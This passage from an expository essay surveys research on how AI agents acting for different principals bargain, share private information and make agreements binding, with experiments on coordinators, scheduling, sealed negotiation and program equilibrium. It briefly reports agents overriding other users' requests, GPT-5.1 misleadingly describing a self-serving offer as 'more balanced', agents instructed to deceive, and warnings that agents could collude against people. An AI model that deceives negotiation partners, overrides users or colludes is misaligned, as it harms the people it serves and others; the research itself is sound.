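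A compromise can more easily be based on need or equality rather than power when the parties can't leave. A company whose agents share a computing budget can decide that urgent work comes first, because no team can take its share of the budget elsewhere. But agents that represent unrelated principals have to offer each principal at least what it would get without a deal.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems treat Nash's plan as an ideal and approximate it when working it out would take too long. An agent might simulate a negotiation among the people affected, use weights that people settled earlier, or follow a fixed rule. Levine and colleagues consider equal weights a reasonable default. Their agent picks the method with the highest expected product of gains after subtracting the effort of using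 it. A non-interference rule can therefore be the right choice if a better plan would take too much effort to find.

The subtraction makes the choice of method depend on units again, though. Suppose we subtract 3 for the computation needed to work out Nash's plan for the 12 fields, and nothing for a rule of thumb that would farm 8 and flood 4. Nash's plan scores 18 − 3 = 15 and the rule of thumb scores 8 × 2 = 16, so the agent should use the rule of thumb. If the trust's values are written in units half as large, the scores become 36 − 3 = 33 and 32, and the agent should work out Nash's plan instead. Nothing about the fields has changed, so an agent that chooses its method this way first needs an agreed scale.

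### Parties with different expectations

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties agree about how likely each outcome is. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed that fixed weights can be inefficient when the parties disagree about these probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with an example involving two people and a cake.

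Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

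No fixed weights can produce that policy. If the robot gives Alice's interests between a third and two thirds of the total weight, its best choice is always to halve the cake. If it gives them more than two thirds, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour.

Critch and Russell prove that an efficient shared policy has to do two things. It must judge how well each action serves a party by that party's own beliefs. It must also adjust the weights as evidence arrives, according to this rule:

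*current weight* ∝ *starting weight* × *probability the party gave to what the agent has observed*

The last term takes the agent's own past actions as given. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the robot gives Alice 90% of the total weight and all of the cake. If Alice had been only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, Alice would have had 60% of the weight and the robot would have halved the cake. Both would have preferred this to a bet, which would have been worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each, less than the 20 from half a cake. When the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change and Harsanyi's result holds.

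The weights can shift drastically over several observations. Suppose the charity thinks each summer has a 60% chance of being dry, and the trust thinks 30%. Each dry summer then doubles the charity's weight relative to the trust's. If the weights started equal, the charity's is eight times the trust's after three dry summers in a row. The trust agreed to this because it thought the chance of three in a row was below 3%. After those summers it would want to leave the plan, and Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if the parties still keep them after losing their bets.

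The bet on the cake may also not be a real improvement. Whoever wins, the two get a total of 30, whereas splitting the cake in half would give them 40. If red and green are equally likely, each can expect only 15. Each expects 27 only because they disagree about the colour, and at least one of them is badly wrong.

They would often do better to compare their evidence first. The theorem applies to parties that already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch points out that if Bob has seen something Alice hasn't, she might give up some of her weight in return for the information. Tomasik expects very rational agents to settle factual disputes more easily than disputes about values. AI agents that run on the same model and can read the same records would presumably have little left to bet on.

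Critch also stresses that efficiency is a weak requirement. A policy that serves one party and completely ignores the other is efficient, because any change would make the favoured party worse off. The theorem doesn't account for fallbacks, and it gives the parties no reason to report their beliefs and values honestly.

### One coordinator or an agent for every user

Critch and Russell hoped people would come to share software of this kind, such as one office assistant that a whole team controls instead of a personal assistant for each member. Paliskara and colleagues compared a single shared coordinator with a separate agent for each user in 77 scenarios across four settings, with up to five models in each setting.

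Two of the settings are the shared computing budget and the group orders and bookings described earlier. In the third, four users each wanted a fix merged into shared software before a release deadline, but there were too few test machines to check every fix in time. In the fourth, patients with urgent problems called a fully booked clinic. An agent succeeded if it booked the urgent patient by the deadline and found a new appointment for the patient it displaced.

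The table gives Claude Opus 5's results in three of the settings. The first two rows are percentages of the best possible result, and the third is the percentage of urgent cases the agents handled successfully. The last column shows what separate agents achieved with the best remedy the researchers tried.

| | Coordinator | Separate agents with messages | Separate agents with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
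| **Computing budget** | 64 | 30 | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| **Software release** | 92 | 81 | 97 |
| **Clinic** | 84.3 | 70.5 | 95.3 |

In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as separate agents. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 on the computing budget, but its coordinator still scored higher than its separate agents, at 32% compared with 12%.

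In one of the budget scenarios, the agents had a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), but four researchers' jobs needed 288 million. Nadia's jobs would provide evidence for an executive review on Monday. Viktor wanted ten experiments for a paper, though the later ones were less useful than the first few. Omar's jobs were routine checks, and Rosa said hers could wait until Friday. Running Nadia's jobs first uses 72 million tokens and leaves enough for five of Viktor's experiments. Somebody has to stop most of the other jobs early, before they use up tokens without finishing.

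Separate agents often failed to do this. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. Larger teams also scored lower, and the researchers linked this most strongly to spending on jobs that never finished. In the software release, separate agents merged fixes in order of value for 19 to 49% of pairs, while the coordinator did so for 97 to 100%.

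The agents also overrode each other. In 65 to 77% of the group orders and bookings, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against another user's request, such as removing an item that user had asked for. The researchers then gave Claude agents written rules against overriding others and checking out early. Results improved, but the teams still performed well below the coordinator. The overrides also continued, so instructions alone are evidently not enough to enforce non-interference.

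The most effective remedy differed between the two settings. For the computing budget, the researchers added a team lead, an extra agent that had no jobs and directed the others. Every version with a lead beat the leaderless team. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, the team did better than the coordinator when there were 4 or 8 users, but not when there were 16. For the software release, they told every agent the release manager's order of priority and had a lead announce at the start which fix to drop.

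In the clinic, the researchers instructed the agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from another caller, and to make the booking before the call ended. For group orders, a lead made no difference, but software that blocked an agent from checking out until it had read its messages did help. When the researchers reran failed orders and bookings this way, Opus 5 agents honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when they reran them unchanged.

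The coordinator had two advantages over the separate agents. It could follow one plan, and it received every user's request directly. Its higher scores don't show how much each advantage contributed. The remedies give a better idea, because in the software release, Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority did about as well without a lead. They therefore gained from a shared plan with no single agent in charge, which fits Treutlein's finding that separate agents need common weights.

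The clinic results support the same conclusion. In 80% of the cases where a patient's details arrived over several calls and the Opus 5 team missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Often the agents knew enough but gave the patient a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment. In the group orders, by contrast, the problem was mostly unread messages. The team lead's success with the budget is harder to interpret, because the researchers told the lead to put the budget where it did the most good, while they told the coordinator only to do its best for everyone.

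In all these cases, the researchers or a manager supplied the priorities, so the experiments are good evidence that agents gain a lot from following a common plan, but they don't show that agents with different principals could agree on one. The budget scores are also weighted sums, so a plan can score high even if some users get nothing. The lead's instructions even described a zero allocation as "a normal, defensible outcome". Nash's rule would never choose a plan that gave one user no gain if another plan helped everybody, since one zero makes the product zero.

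The budget experiment didn't include a real boundary either, because the separate agents had no protected shares and any of them could cancel anybody's job. Equal quotas of 25 million tokens would have let Nadia finish 13 of her 40 jobs and Viktor 4 of his 10. Rosa's quota would have covered little more than a quarter of her two-stage job, and a stage counted only when it was complete. Quotas would have wasted some of the budget this way, but they would also have stopped one user's jobs from using up everyone else's tokens. Opus 5 agents that couldn't communicate scored only 7% without quotas, so even a crude boundary might have been a large improvement.

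## What agents must reveal to make a trade

The single coordinator did well in those experiments partly because every user told it directly what they wanted. Agents with different principals have to decide how much to tell each other. A deal may require an agent to disclose what it values, what it would have done without the deal, what it can do, and whether it has kept its side. The table shows what the wetland trust would need to know about the charity if both agreed to hold back, and what it needs to know under a fixed boundary.

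| | Deal to refrain | Fixed boundary |
|---|---|---|
| **Values** | Whether the charity prefers mutual restraint | Nothing |
| **Plans without a deal** | Whether the charity would really have pumped | Nothing |
| **Abilities** | Whether the pump works and the agent controls it | Who controls the pump |
| **Performance** | Whether the pump stayed off all summer | Whether the charity interfered with the flood bank |

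The trust needs to know little under the boundary because it relies on the charity only to keep away from the flood bank.

In a simple exchange of restraint, each agent only has to answer a yes-or-no question about its values. If the agents bargain over a payment or over many issues at once, the terms depend on how much each side cares, so each has a reason to mislead the other.

### Factual and counterfactual trust

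Ord expects factual trust, the confidence that the other party will keep its promise, to be harder to establish in moral trade than at a greengrocer's, because promises like Paul's run for years and Victoria isn't there when he eats. But the usual remedies still work. Victoria can show Paul her donation receipts at the end of the tax year, and either can call off the deal if the other stops. Each can also put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat. If the charity could gain 2 by secretly pumping and the trust would catch it one time in ten, a deposit of more than 20 would make the expected loss from cheating greater than the gain.

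Counterfactual trust is even harder to establish, because a meter that shows whether the pump ran cannot show whether it would have run without the deal. Ord thinks contract law cannot help with this. Even Paul may not know whether he would have given up meat that year without the deal, and the longer a deal lasts, the harder it is to tell. Ord therefore expects the problem to be smallest in short deals between friends or people of known character.

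A party can still accept a deal if it has some doubt about what the other side would do without one. Suppose the trust thinks there is a probability *p* that the charity would pump without a deal. By agreeing to hold back, the trust gives up 2 and avoids an expected loss of 5*p*, so it should agree if *p* is above 0.4. If arranging the deal takes another 1 from each side, *p* has to be above 0.6. In the vote-swapping trial described earlier, about a quarter of the unmatched participants said they had voted for Clinton anyway, so *p* was roughly 0.75.

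*Counterfactual Trust* (jefftk, 2014) points out that shoppers never wonder whether the shop would have given them milk for free. That doubt is much more common when somebody sells a promise not to do something. Suppose a neighbour offers, for a fee, not to add a storey that would block your view of the sea. You can't easily tell whether the neighbour wants the storey or thought of it only to get the fee. Similarly, the trust's agent could draw up plans for flood banks it has no use for and offer to cancel them.

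### Bargaining over private values

Even if both sides keep their promises, they may fail to make a worthwhile deal because neither knows how much the other values it. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a seller and a buyer who each know their own value for an object but know only the range of the other's. They proved that if the two ranges overlap and any value within them is possible, no method of bargaining can ensure a sale every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The theorem assumes that either party may refuse to take part, that both act in their own interest, and that no outsider adds money.

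Rewarding honesty is expensive. The price the buyer pays must not depend on what it reports, or it would have a reason to understate its value. The buyer could therefore pay exactly the seller's value. Similarly, the seller could receive exactly the buyer's value, which would leave it no reason to overstate its own. If the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.8. Someone else must then supply the missing 0.5, which equals the whole gain from the trade.

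In the standard case, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that ensuring every worthwhile sale then requires an average subsidy of at least 1/6, which equals the average gain from making all those sales. Without a subsidy, the best method makes a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

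One simple game achieves this. The two parties name prices at the same moment and, if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, trade at the midpoint. With *s* for the seller's value and *b* for the buyer's, their best strategies are:

seller asks ⅔*s* + ¼

buyer offers ⅔*b* + 1/12

The seller asks for more than *s* unless *s* is above ¾, and the buyer offers less than *b* unless *b* is below ¼. The offer reaches the asking price only when *b* − *s* is at least ¼. The average gain is then

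∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d*, from *d* = ¼ to 1, = 9/64

where *d* is the difference between the two values. Dividing 9/64 by 1/6 gives 27/32, so the parties capture about 84% of the possible gains. They miss 7/16 of all worthwhile trades, but those are the ones with the least to gain.

Suppose the trust has the right to open its flood bank, and the charity wants to pay it not to. Each knows only that the other's stake is between $0 and $10,000. If opening the bank is worth $2,000 to the trust and would cost the charity $5,000, the trust asks for $3,830, the charity offers $4,170, and they settle at $4,000. If the flood would cost the charity $4,000, the charity offers only $3,500, which is less than the trust asks. They make no deal, and the trust opens the bank even though the charity loses $2,000 more than the trust gains.

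A much less demanding arrangement does nearly as well in the standard case. Someone fixes the price at ½, and each party says only whether it accepts. Neither can gain by lying, and on average they still capture three quarters of the possible gains. This requires someone to choose a sensible price, much as non-interference requires someone to draw a sensible boundary.

*T* therefore cannot fall to zero just because AI agents make messages almost free, though Krier hoped it would come close. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) treats private information as a basic transaction cost in its own right. But the theorem doesn't apply when both sides already know that a trade is worthwhile. If everyone knows that preventing the flood is worth at least 4 to the charity and that opening the bank is worth at most 3 to the trust, a fixed price of 3.5 always works.

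### When the fallback is private

Van Damme and Lang (2022), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, study cases where the parties know what every possible agreement is worth to each of them, and that some agreement is better than none, but don't know each other's fallback, meaning how well the other would do without an agreement. The parties can always reach an efficient agreement, for example by dividing things equally whatever anyone claims about their fallback. But a rule that always leads to an efficient agreement cannot give a party better terms on average for having a better fallback. Van Damme and Lang prove this when the parties can transfer value at a constant rate, as they can with money, and any combination of fallbacks is possible. It also holds without a constant rate if the two fallbacks are unrelated.

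If unrelated parties could get better terms just by reporting better fallbacks, they would all do so. This would undermine Nash's rule, which uses the fallbacks to choose the plan. In the example of the 12 idle fields, if neither side has a fallback, the charity farms 6 fields and the trust floods 6. If the charity falsely claims that it could rent land as good as 4 of the fields, Nash's rule gives it 8. If the trust also invents an equally good alternative, each gets 6 again. If each claims an alternative as good as 7 fields, no division of the 12 seems acceptable to both, and the fields stay idle.

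Negotiation manuals advise people to improve their best alternative to a deal because a good alternative gives them more power, which assumes that the other side can see it. An agent that says it has a rival offer should get no better terms unless it can prove that the offer exists. A rule could give better terms to agents that claim a rival offer, and make bluffing risky by sometimes ending the talks without a deal. But both sides would know that they could still do better by agreeing, and van Damme and Lang point out that they would then want to reopen the talks.

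### What a partner can do with the information

If an agent reveals the worst terms it would accept, its partner no longer has to guess them, but can also push for exactly those terms. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten language models in three kinds of market and varied how much each agent learned about the others. In one market, a buyer and a seller took turns making offers, with at most six messages in total. Some pairs learned only whether any price would benefit both, while others learned each other's exact price limits.

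When Grok 4.7 agents knew the exact limits, they agreed every time, compared with 80% of the time when they knew only whether a deal was possible. But whoever spoke first took most of the gain. Sellers got 98.7% of it when they opened and 17.4% when they responded. Claude Opus 5.5 agents with the same information divided the gain almost equally when they had time to talk, but very unevenly when they were limited to two messages, one offer and one reply.

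Revealing exact values can also leave every agent worse off. In an auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price at the same time. When the agents knew everyone's exact values, the sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less, so many worthwhile trades failed. Groups of Opus 5.5 agents captured 64.1% of the possible gains when they knew exact values and 94.6% when they knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 62.1% and 97.4%.

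The results differed when a good trade was hard to find. In a third market, two agents exchanged goods they valued differently. With two kinds of goods, exact values helped some models and harmed others. With ten kinds, exact values raised total gains for nine of the ten models and made almost no difference for the tenth. Agents planning the use of a whole valley therefore probably need more information than agents deciding the price of one flood bank, who can manage with little.

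Agents may also mislead each other. In one conversation, GPT-5.1 described a counteroffer as "more balanced" although it raised the model's own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. Its partner objected, and they settled on more even terms. The researchers supplied the figures in these experiments, so no agent could falsify the disclosed values. Agents that report their own values would have more opportunities to lie.

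The other side can keep using a disclosed figure after the deal. If the trust learns that a flood costs the charity 5, it can ask for nearly 5 every summer. The figure may also reveal how much the charity depends on one harvest, which its staff might not want a landlord or a competitor for grants to know.

### Scheduling between private calendars

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured this tension in scheduling meetings, a task that assistants already do for people. Five agents, each managing a private calendar with 16 slots, had to arrange five meetings one after another, each with three participants. The agents could send messages and move existing errands, but could not see each other's calendars. A meeting counted only if all its participants put it in the same slot. In half of the 90 tasks, every errand was equally easy to move, and in the rest some were up to three times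 as hard to move as others.

The researchers first ran simple programs that exchanged fixed kinds of information. The table shows the results with varied costs. Excess cost is the disruption beyond what a perfect scheduler would have caused for the same meetings, and leakage is how much the messages revealed about which slots were busy.

| What each program sends | Meetings scheduled | Excess cost | Leakage |
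|---|---|---|---|
| **The cost of every slot, to the organiser** | 100% | 0.32 | 12.40 |
| **Scores for a broad set of slots** | 99.1% | 0.46 | 23.55 |
| **Only replies to proposed slots** | 63.1% | 3.64 | 0.08 |
| **A narrow set of offers that protects privacy** | 48.9% | 2.08 | 0.00 |

The programs that revealed almost nothing failed to schedule between a third and a half of the meetings. But revealing more did not always help. Sending every cost to one organiser worked slightly better than exchanging scores more widely, and leaked about half as much information.

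Seven language models then did the same tasks in mixed groups. When costs varied, they scheduled 77% to 84% of their meetings. The number of messages they sent did not predict how well they did. Zou and colleagues estimated leakage by asking each agent what it had come to believe about the others' calendars, so the models' leakage figures can't be compared with those in the table.

GPT-5.4 Mini leaked relatively little (4.60), but it had by far the highest excess cost (1.49) and divided the burden least evenly. It proposed slots and reported when it was free about as often as the other models did, but it mentioned its own costs or constraints only 6.3% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the others. Its partners therefore couldn't tell whose errand would cost the least to move. The instructions forbade agents to share their cost figures and let them describe a move only as easy or hard,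 so GPT-5.4 Mini may have followed the instructions more strictly.

Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest leakage (3.49), the lowest excess cost (0.24) and the most evenly shared burdens, although it played only a third as many games as GPT-5.4 Mini. An agent can evidently share the facts that matter without exposing its whole calendar. None of the agents revealed why a slot was busy, for example because of a clinic appointment. But CalBench assumes that agents tell the truth, and a selfish agent could claim that every errand is hard to move and leave all the rearranging to the others.

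### Intermediaries and sealed negotiations

Two agents can tell their values to a neutral intermediary instead of to each other. When Erdogan and colleagues gave a mediator both sides' exact values and told it to maximise their total gain, the results were close to the best possible. Agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better with less detail. The mediator kept each side from using the other's exact values against it, but the researchers had supplied those values, so neither side could misstate them. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem already covers parties who report in confidence to a broker, so secrecy alone cannot remove the loss it describes.

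The intermediary also has to be trustworthy. An auctioneer who sees every bid can use that knowledge against the bidders. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a research plan from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), warns that if agents always meet through shared platforms, a few companies could see everything that passes between the agents.

A sealed computation could take the intermediary's place. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer's hardware whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. It can also produce an attestation, a signed report of which program is running inside. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such an environment to help inventors, who must describe an idea to sell it but may lose it once they do. The inventor's agent reveals everything to an investor's agent inside the environment.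 If they agree on a price, the program releases the invention and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes the whole conversation.

Suppose the invention is worth 1 with the investor's help and 0.5 without it. If the investor could copy the idea, the inventor would reveal nothing and get 0.5, and the investor would get nothing. In the sealed environment, the agents split the extra 0.5 equally, so the inventor gets 0.75 and the investor gets 0.25. To limit the damage from a mistaken agent, the investor can cap its budget and the inventor's agent can reject a low price.

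This works well for an invention, which the investor's agent can examine, but less well for the charity's losses from a flood, because the trust's agent still has to rely on the charity's report of them. The terms of a deal can also reveal what the sealed environment was supposed to hide. When the charity offered 4.17 and the two sides settled at the midpoint, 4, the charity could work out that the trust had asked for 3.83. If it also knew how the trust calculates its asking price, it could work out that opening the bank was worth only 2 to the trust, and it might offer 2.1 next summer.

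An AI agent's memory can be erased after a negotiation, unlike a person's. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, show that a believable promise to forget can make new deals possible. For example, a buyer could inspect secret information and then forget all of it if the buyer decided not to buy. The promise is believable only if no copy survives elsewhere. Researchers have extracted secrets from protected hardware by studying its timing and memory use patterns. Careful programming reduces these leaks but doesn't rule them out.

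Stephenson and colleagues therefore set a limit on the value of a secret that the hardware can protect. If a breach by a single hardware provider would be detected with probability *q* and bring a penalty *C*, the provider has no incentive to steal a secret worth up to *qC*/(1 − *q*). With a $10 million penalty, a 50% chance of detection protects a secret worth up to $10 million, but a 20% chance protects one worth only up to $2.5 million. The limit rises if the secret is split among several providers so that a thief would need a number of them to collude.

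The agents also have to recognise when they are safe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models answer an investor's questions about an invention, and had another model score how much each revealed, from 0 to 1. They ran 2,000 trials under four conditions.

| What the agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| **It is not secure** | 0.303 |
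| **It is secure, with no proof** | 0.445 |
| **It is secure, and a check confirms this** | 0.468 |
| **It is secure, but the check fails** | 0.091 |

A failed check made every model more guarded. With a successful check, Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, but GPT-4o and two other models revealed less than they had without a check. On average, an unsupported claim of security increased disclosure almost as much as a confirmed one, so a dishonest investor could get secrets just by claiming that the conversation was secure. The check was simulated, and the environment was not secure in any trial. An obvious precaution is to have ordinary software withhold the secret from the agent until the software has verified the attestation.

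### Proofs, records and inspection

A cryptographic proof can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The charity could prove that it had enough money to pay the trust without showing its accounts, or that it held a pumping permit without handing over the application. ARIA considers this kind of cryptography still impractical for many uses. Secure hardware is practical now but offers weaker guarantees, so ARIA suggests it for deals with less at stake.

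These proofs work for abilities and performance, which leave records. They can't establish how much the charity cares about its harvest, because no record shows that. They also depend on accurate input data. A proof that the water meter read zero all summer is worthless if somebody ran a pipe around the meter. ARIA wants research on ways to authenticate sensor readings and physical events, and its *Scaling Trust* projects have already included a short study at Cambridge on verifiable supply-chain data.

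The programme has nearly £50 million and is offering grants for open-source tools that help agents negotiate securely and report verifiably on what they did. ARIA says a public testing ground called the Arena will open in early 2027. Agents there will run small organisations that trade and make payments, while ARIA rewards rival teams for finding their weaknesses. ARIA plans to score agents on how well they complete their tasks and follow their security policies, such as not leaking data. It also acknowledges that agents skilled in cryptography might use it to collude against people.

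The trust could also ask to inspect the charity's agent. It might test the agent with questions, or read its code and simulate what it would do. Reading the code tells the trust little when a language model makes the decisions, because nobody can read a model's priorities directly from its numerical weights. Schlegel and Sun add that an inspector may see only part of a program and that its owner may change it afterwards. Both problems also affect programs that read each other's code to commit to a deal. An agent's working files may contain its principal's secrets, so the inspection should take place in a sealed environment that releases only the answer to an agreed question.

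Unlike a contract, inspection can provide some evidence of what an agent would have done without a deal. The trust could ask to see plans that the charity's agent had logged before the talks began. An inspector could also run a copy of the agent that had no information about the deal and see whether it scheduled the pump. This would be better evidence than Paul's guess about his future diet, but it would reveal only the agent's plans, which the charity's staff might have overruled. A charity that expected the test could also tell its agent to plan on pumping all summer, whether or not it needed the water.

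## Making an agreement between agents binding

Once the charity's agent and the trust's agent have agreed to hold back, each can still do better by breaking the deal, because its own plan is worth 2 to it whatever the other does. Unless something holds them to the deal, both end up at −3, the same result they would have had under the boundary without negotiating.

Agents with good motives can still be tempted to break the agreement, since the extra harvest feeds hungry people. According to Ord, most consequentialists should break an unenforceable deal if their reputation is safe. They therefore depend more than others on practical ways to make a promise binding.

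### Repeated dealing and deposits

Suppose the two sides can renew the deal every summer, and if either cheats, both go back to the boundary for good. Cheating gains the charity 2 once and then costs it 3 every summer. Let δ be how much next summer's result counts compared with this summer's. The charity should keep its word if

2 ≤ 3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ + … = 3δ/(1 − δ)

which is true when δ is at least 0.4. For any benefit *b* and harm *e*, the condition is δ ≥ *b*/*e*. If the harm were 2.5 instead of 5, the deal would beat the boundary by only 0.5 a summer, and δ would have to be at least 0.8. Deals that barely improve on the boundary are therefore also the hardest to sustain by repetition.

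δ depends on the chance of another round as well as on patience. If each summer has a one-in-five chance of being the last, δ can't be above 0.8. If both sides know which summer will be the last, each expects the other to cheat then, which removes the reason to hold back the summer before, and so on back to the start. Poor monitoring also weakens the deal. If the trust would catch secret pumping only one summer in four, δ would have to be at least 0.73.

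An agent that rarely meets the same partner twice may still keep its agreements if future partners can see its record. The record has to be tied to the principal, though, because an operator could otherwise retire an agent with a bad record and start a new one.

A deposit works even if the parties never meet again. If the trust would catch cheating one time in four, the charity has to put down 8 to cancel the 2 it would gain by cheating. Ord compares this with contract law, which makes it expensive for an actor to back out of a film but doesn't force them to make it.

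Honest parties can lose deposits too. Suppose a faulty meter reports pumping in 5% of summers when there was none. Cheating then raises the chance of losing the deposit by only 20 percentage points, so the deposit has to be 10, and an honest charity loses 0.5 a summer on average, still much less than the 3 it gains from the deal. If the trust received the forfeited money, it would profit from false alarms, so it's safer to send the money to somebody else.

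### Courts, mediators and contracts

The parties can also rely on an outsider to enforce the agreement. Krier, for example, would have courts enforce agents' contracts, but concedes that enforcing some of them might cost more than the contracts are worth. For those, Krier suggests automated escrow and reputation systems.

In game theory, a mediator acts for whoever delegates a decision to it, under rules that everybody knows beforehand. Suppose the charity can give the mediator control of its pump, and the trust can give it control of the flood bank. If both do, the mediator leaves the pump and the bank alone. If only one does, the mediator carries out that party's plan. The charity can't lose by delegating. If the trust delegates too, the charity gets 0 instead of −3, and if the trust doesn't, the mediator pumps, as the charity would have done.

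A contract leaves each party in control of its own actions but makes it pay for breaking the deal. Suppose the values are in thousands of dollars and whoever breaks the deal owes the other side $3,000.

| | Trust holds back | Trust opens the bank |
|---|---|---|
| **Charity holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, −1 |
| **Charity pumps** | −1, −2 | −3, −3 |

The charity and the trust now each do better by holding back, whatever the other does. Any payment above 2 has this effect, provided somebody can make the loser pay and each agent had the authority to bind its principal.

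*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts using six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each one to maximise its own points in four games where selfish play hurts everybody. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, a game of investing and sharing the returns, and a pricing game in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other.

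In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and players saw what had happened in the last three rounds. In the reputation games, players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's record. A fuller version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. In the mediation and contract games, every agent proposed a mediator or a contract, the agents voted, and the winning proposal applied to anyone who accepted it. The study covered more than 50,000 decisions. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everybody defects and 100% is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

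| | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **No device** | 7% | 2% |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 32% | Not calculated |
| **Reputation, fuller record** | 23% | Not calculated |
| **Mediation** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these devices can support full cooperation between rational players, but universal defection is also an equilibrium because no player gains by being the only one to change course. The differences therefore come mostly from how well the models used each device. With contracts, one good proposal was often enough for a whole group, and the best move was easy to see once a contract was in force. GPT-4o and the Qwen model often failed to delegate to a mediator even when it would have helped them. Reputation confused the models more, and they cooperated less with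 partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

The contract and mediation scores show that agents can design and accept binding deals, but they assume perfect enforcement, because the researchers' software made every payment and carried out every mediator's move. The 59% score for repetition is a better guide to how agents would do without an enforcer, though it applies only to agents that keep meeting the same partner. All six models are also well behind the current best models.

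Payoffs under contracts differed widely between models. When all models were equally common, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the full-cooperation payoff, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers found could be too nice, earned 56%.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004) showed in *Program Equilibrium* that two agents that will meet only once, with no court and no deposit, can still bind themselves if each can read the other's program before either acts. Each agent submits a program that will act for it. In the marsh example, each could submit a program that holds back if the other side's program is identical to its own code and goes ahead otherwise.

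If both sides submit this program, both hold back and get 0. If the trust submits anything else, the charity's program runs the pump, and the trust can get at most −3. Neither side gains by switching programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. Nobody has to remember a breach or punish it later, because the punishment is already in the code. But each side needs proof that the code it reads is the code that will run, such as an attestation from secure hardware.

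An exact match is a fragile test. One extra space in the trust's program would start the pump, and if two developers wrote the same rule in different words, the two sides would flood and drain each other's land. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for this reason.

One remedy is a program that holds back only if it can find a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will hold back too. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell proved in 2022 that two such programs do hold back if the permitted length is great enough, even though the rule looks circular. If a short proof existed that both will hold back, both programs would find it and so hold back. The programs can prove this "if" statement, and a theorem by the logician Martin Löb turns that proof into a proof that both will hold back. *Formalization, Transparency,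 and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since put the theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

Proving things about a large program that a rival wrote is hardly practical, so another option is to run the program and see what it does. But two programs that run each other could go on forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) prevents this with a program that holds back with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 runs on average. The last run always decides to hold back, and every earlier run copies that decision. A program that always pumps would face a partner that holds back only 5% of the time, and would average −2.75.

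Language models can now read code and judge roughly what it will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) presents this approach as a practical form of program equilibrium. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time on code stripped of comments and class names, and 84% of the time when nearly every other name was scrambled as well.

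That may be accurate enough for the marsh. Suppose each agent misreads an honest partner 12% of the time and, when it does, goes ahead with its own plan. Two honest agents would then average −0.36 each, much better than the −3 each would get under the boundary. An agent that cheated and fooled its partner 12% of the time would average −2.4, so it would still do better by being honest. A rival that wrote its code to mislead might fool its partner more often.

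In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, then rewrite them over ten stages after seeing the opponent's previous version. The researchers told some agents to deceive when it was to their advantage. These agents wrote programs with feints but did not earn much more than their opponents. The programs examined each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when the agents relied more on earlier play. The agents mostly fell back on ordinary reciprocity with a partner they kept meeting.

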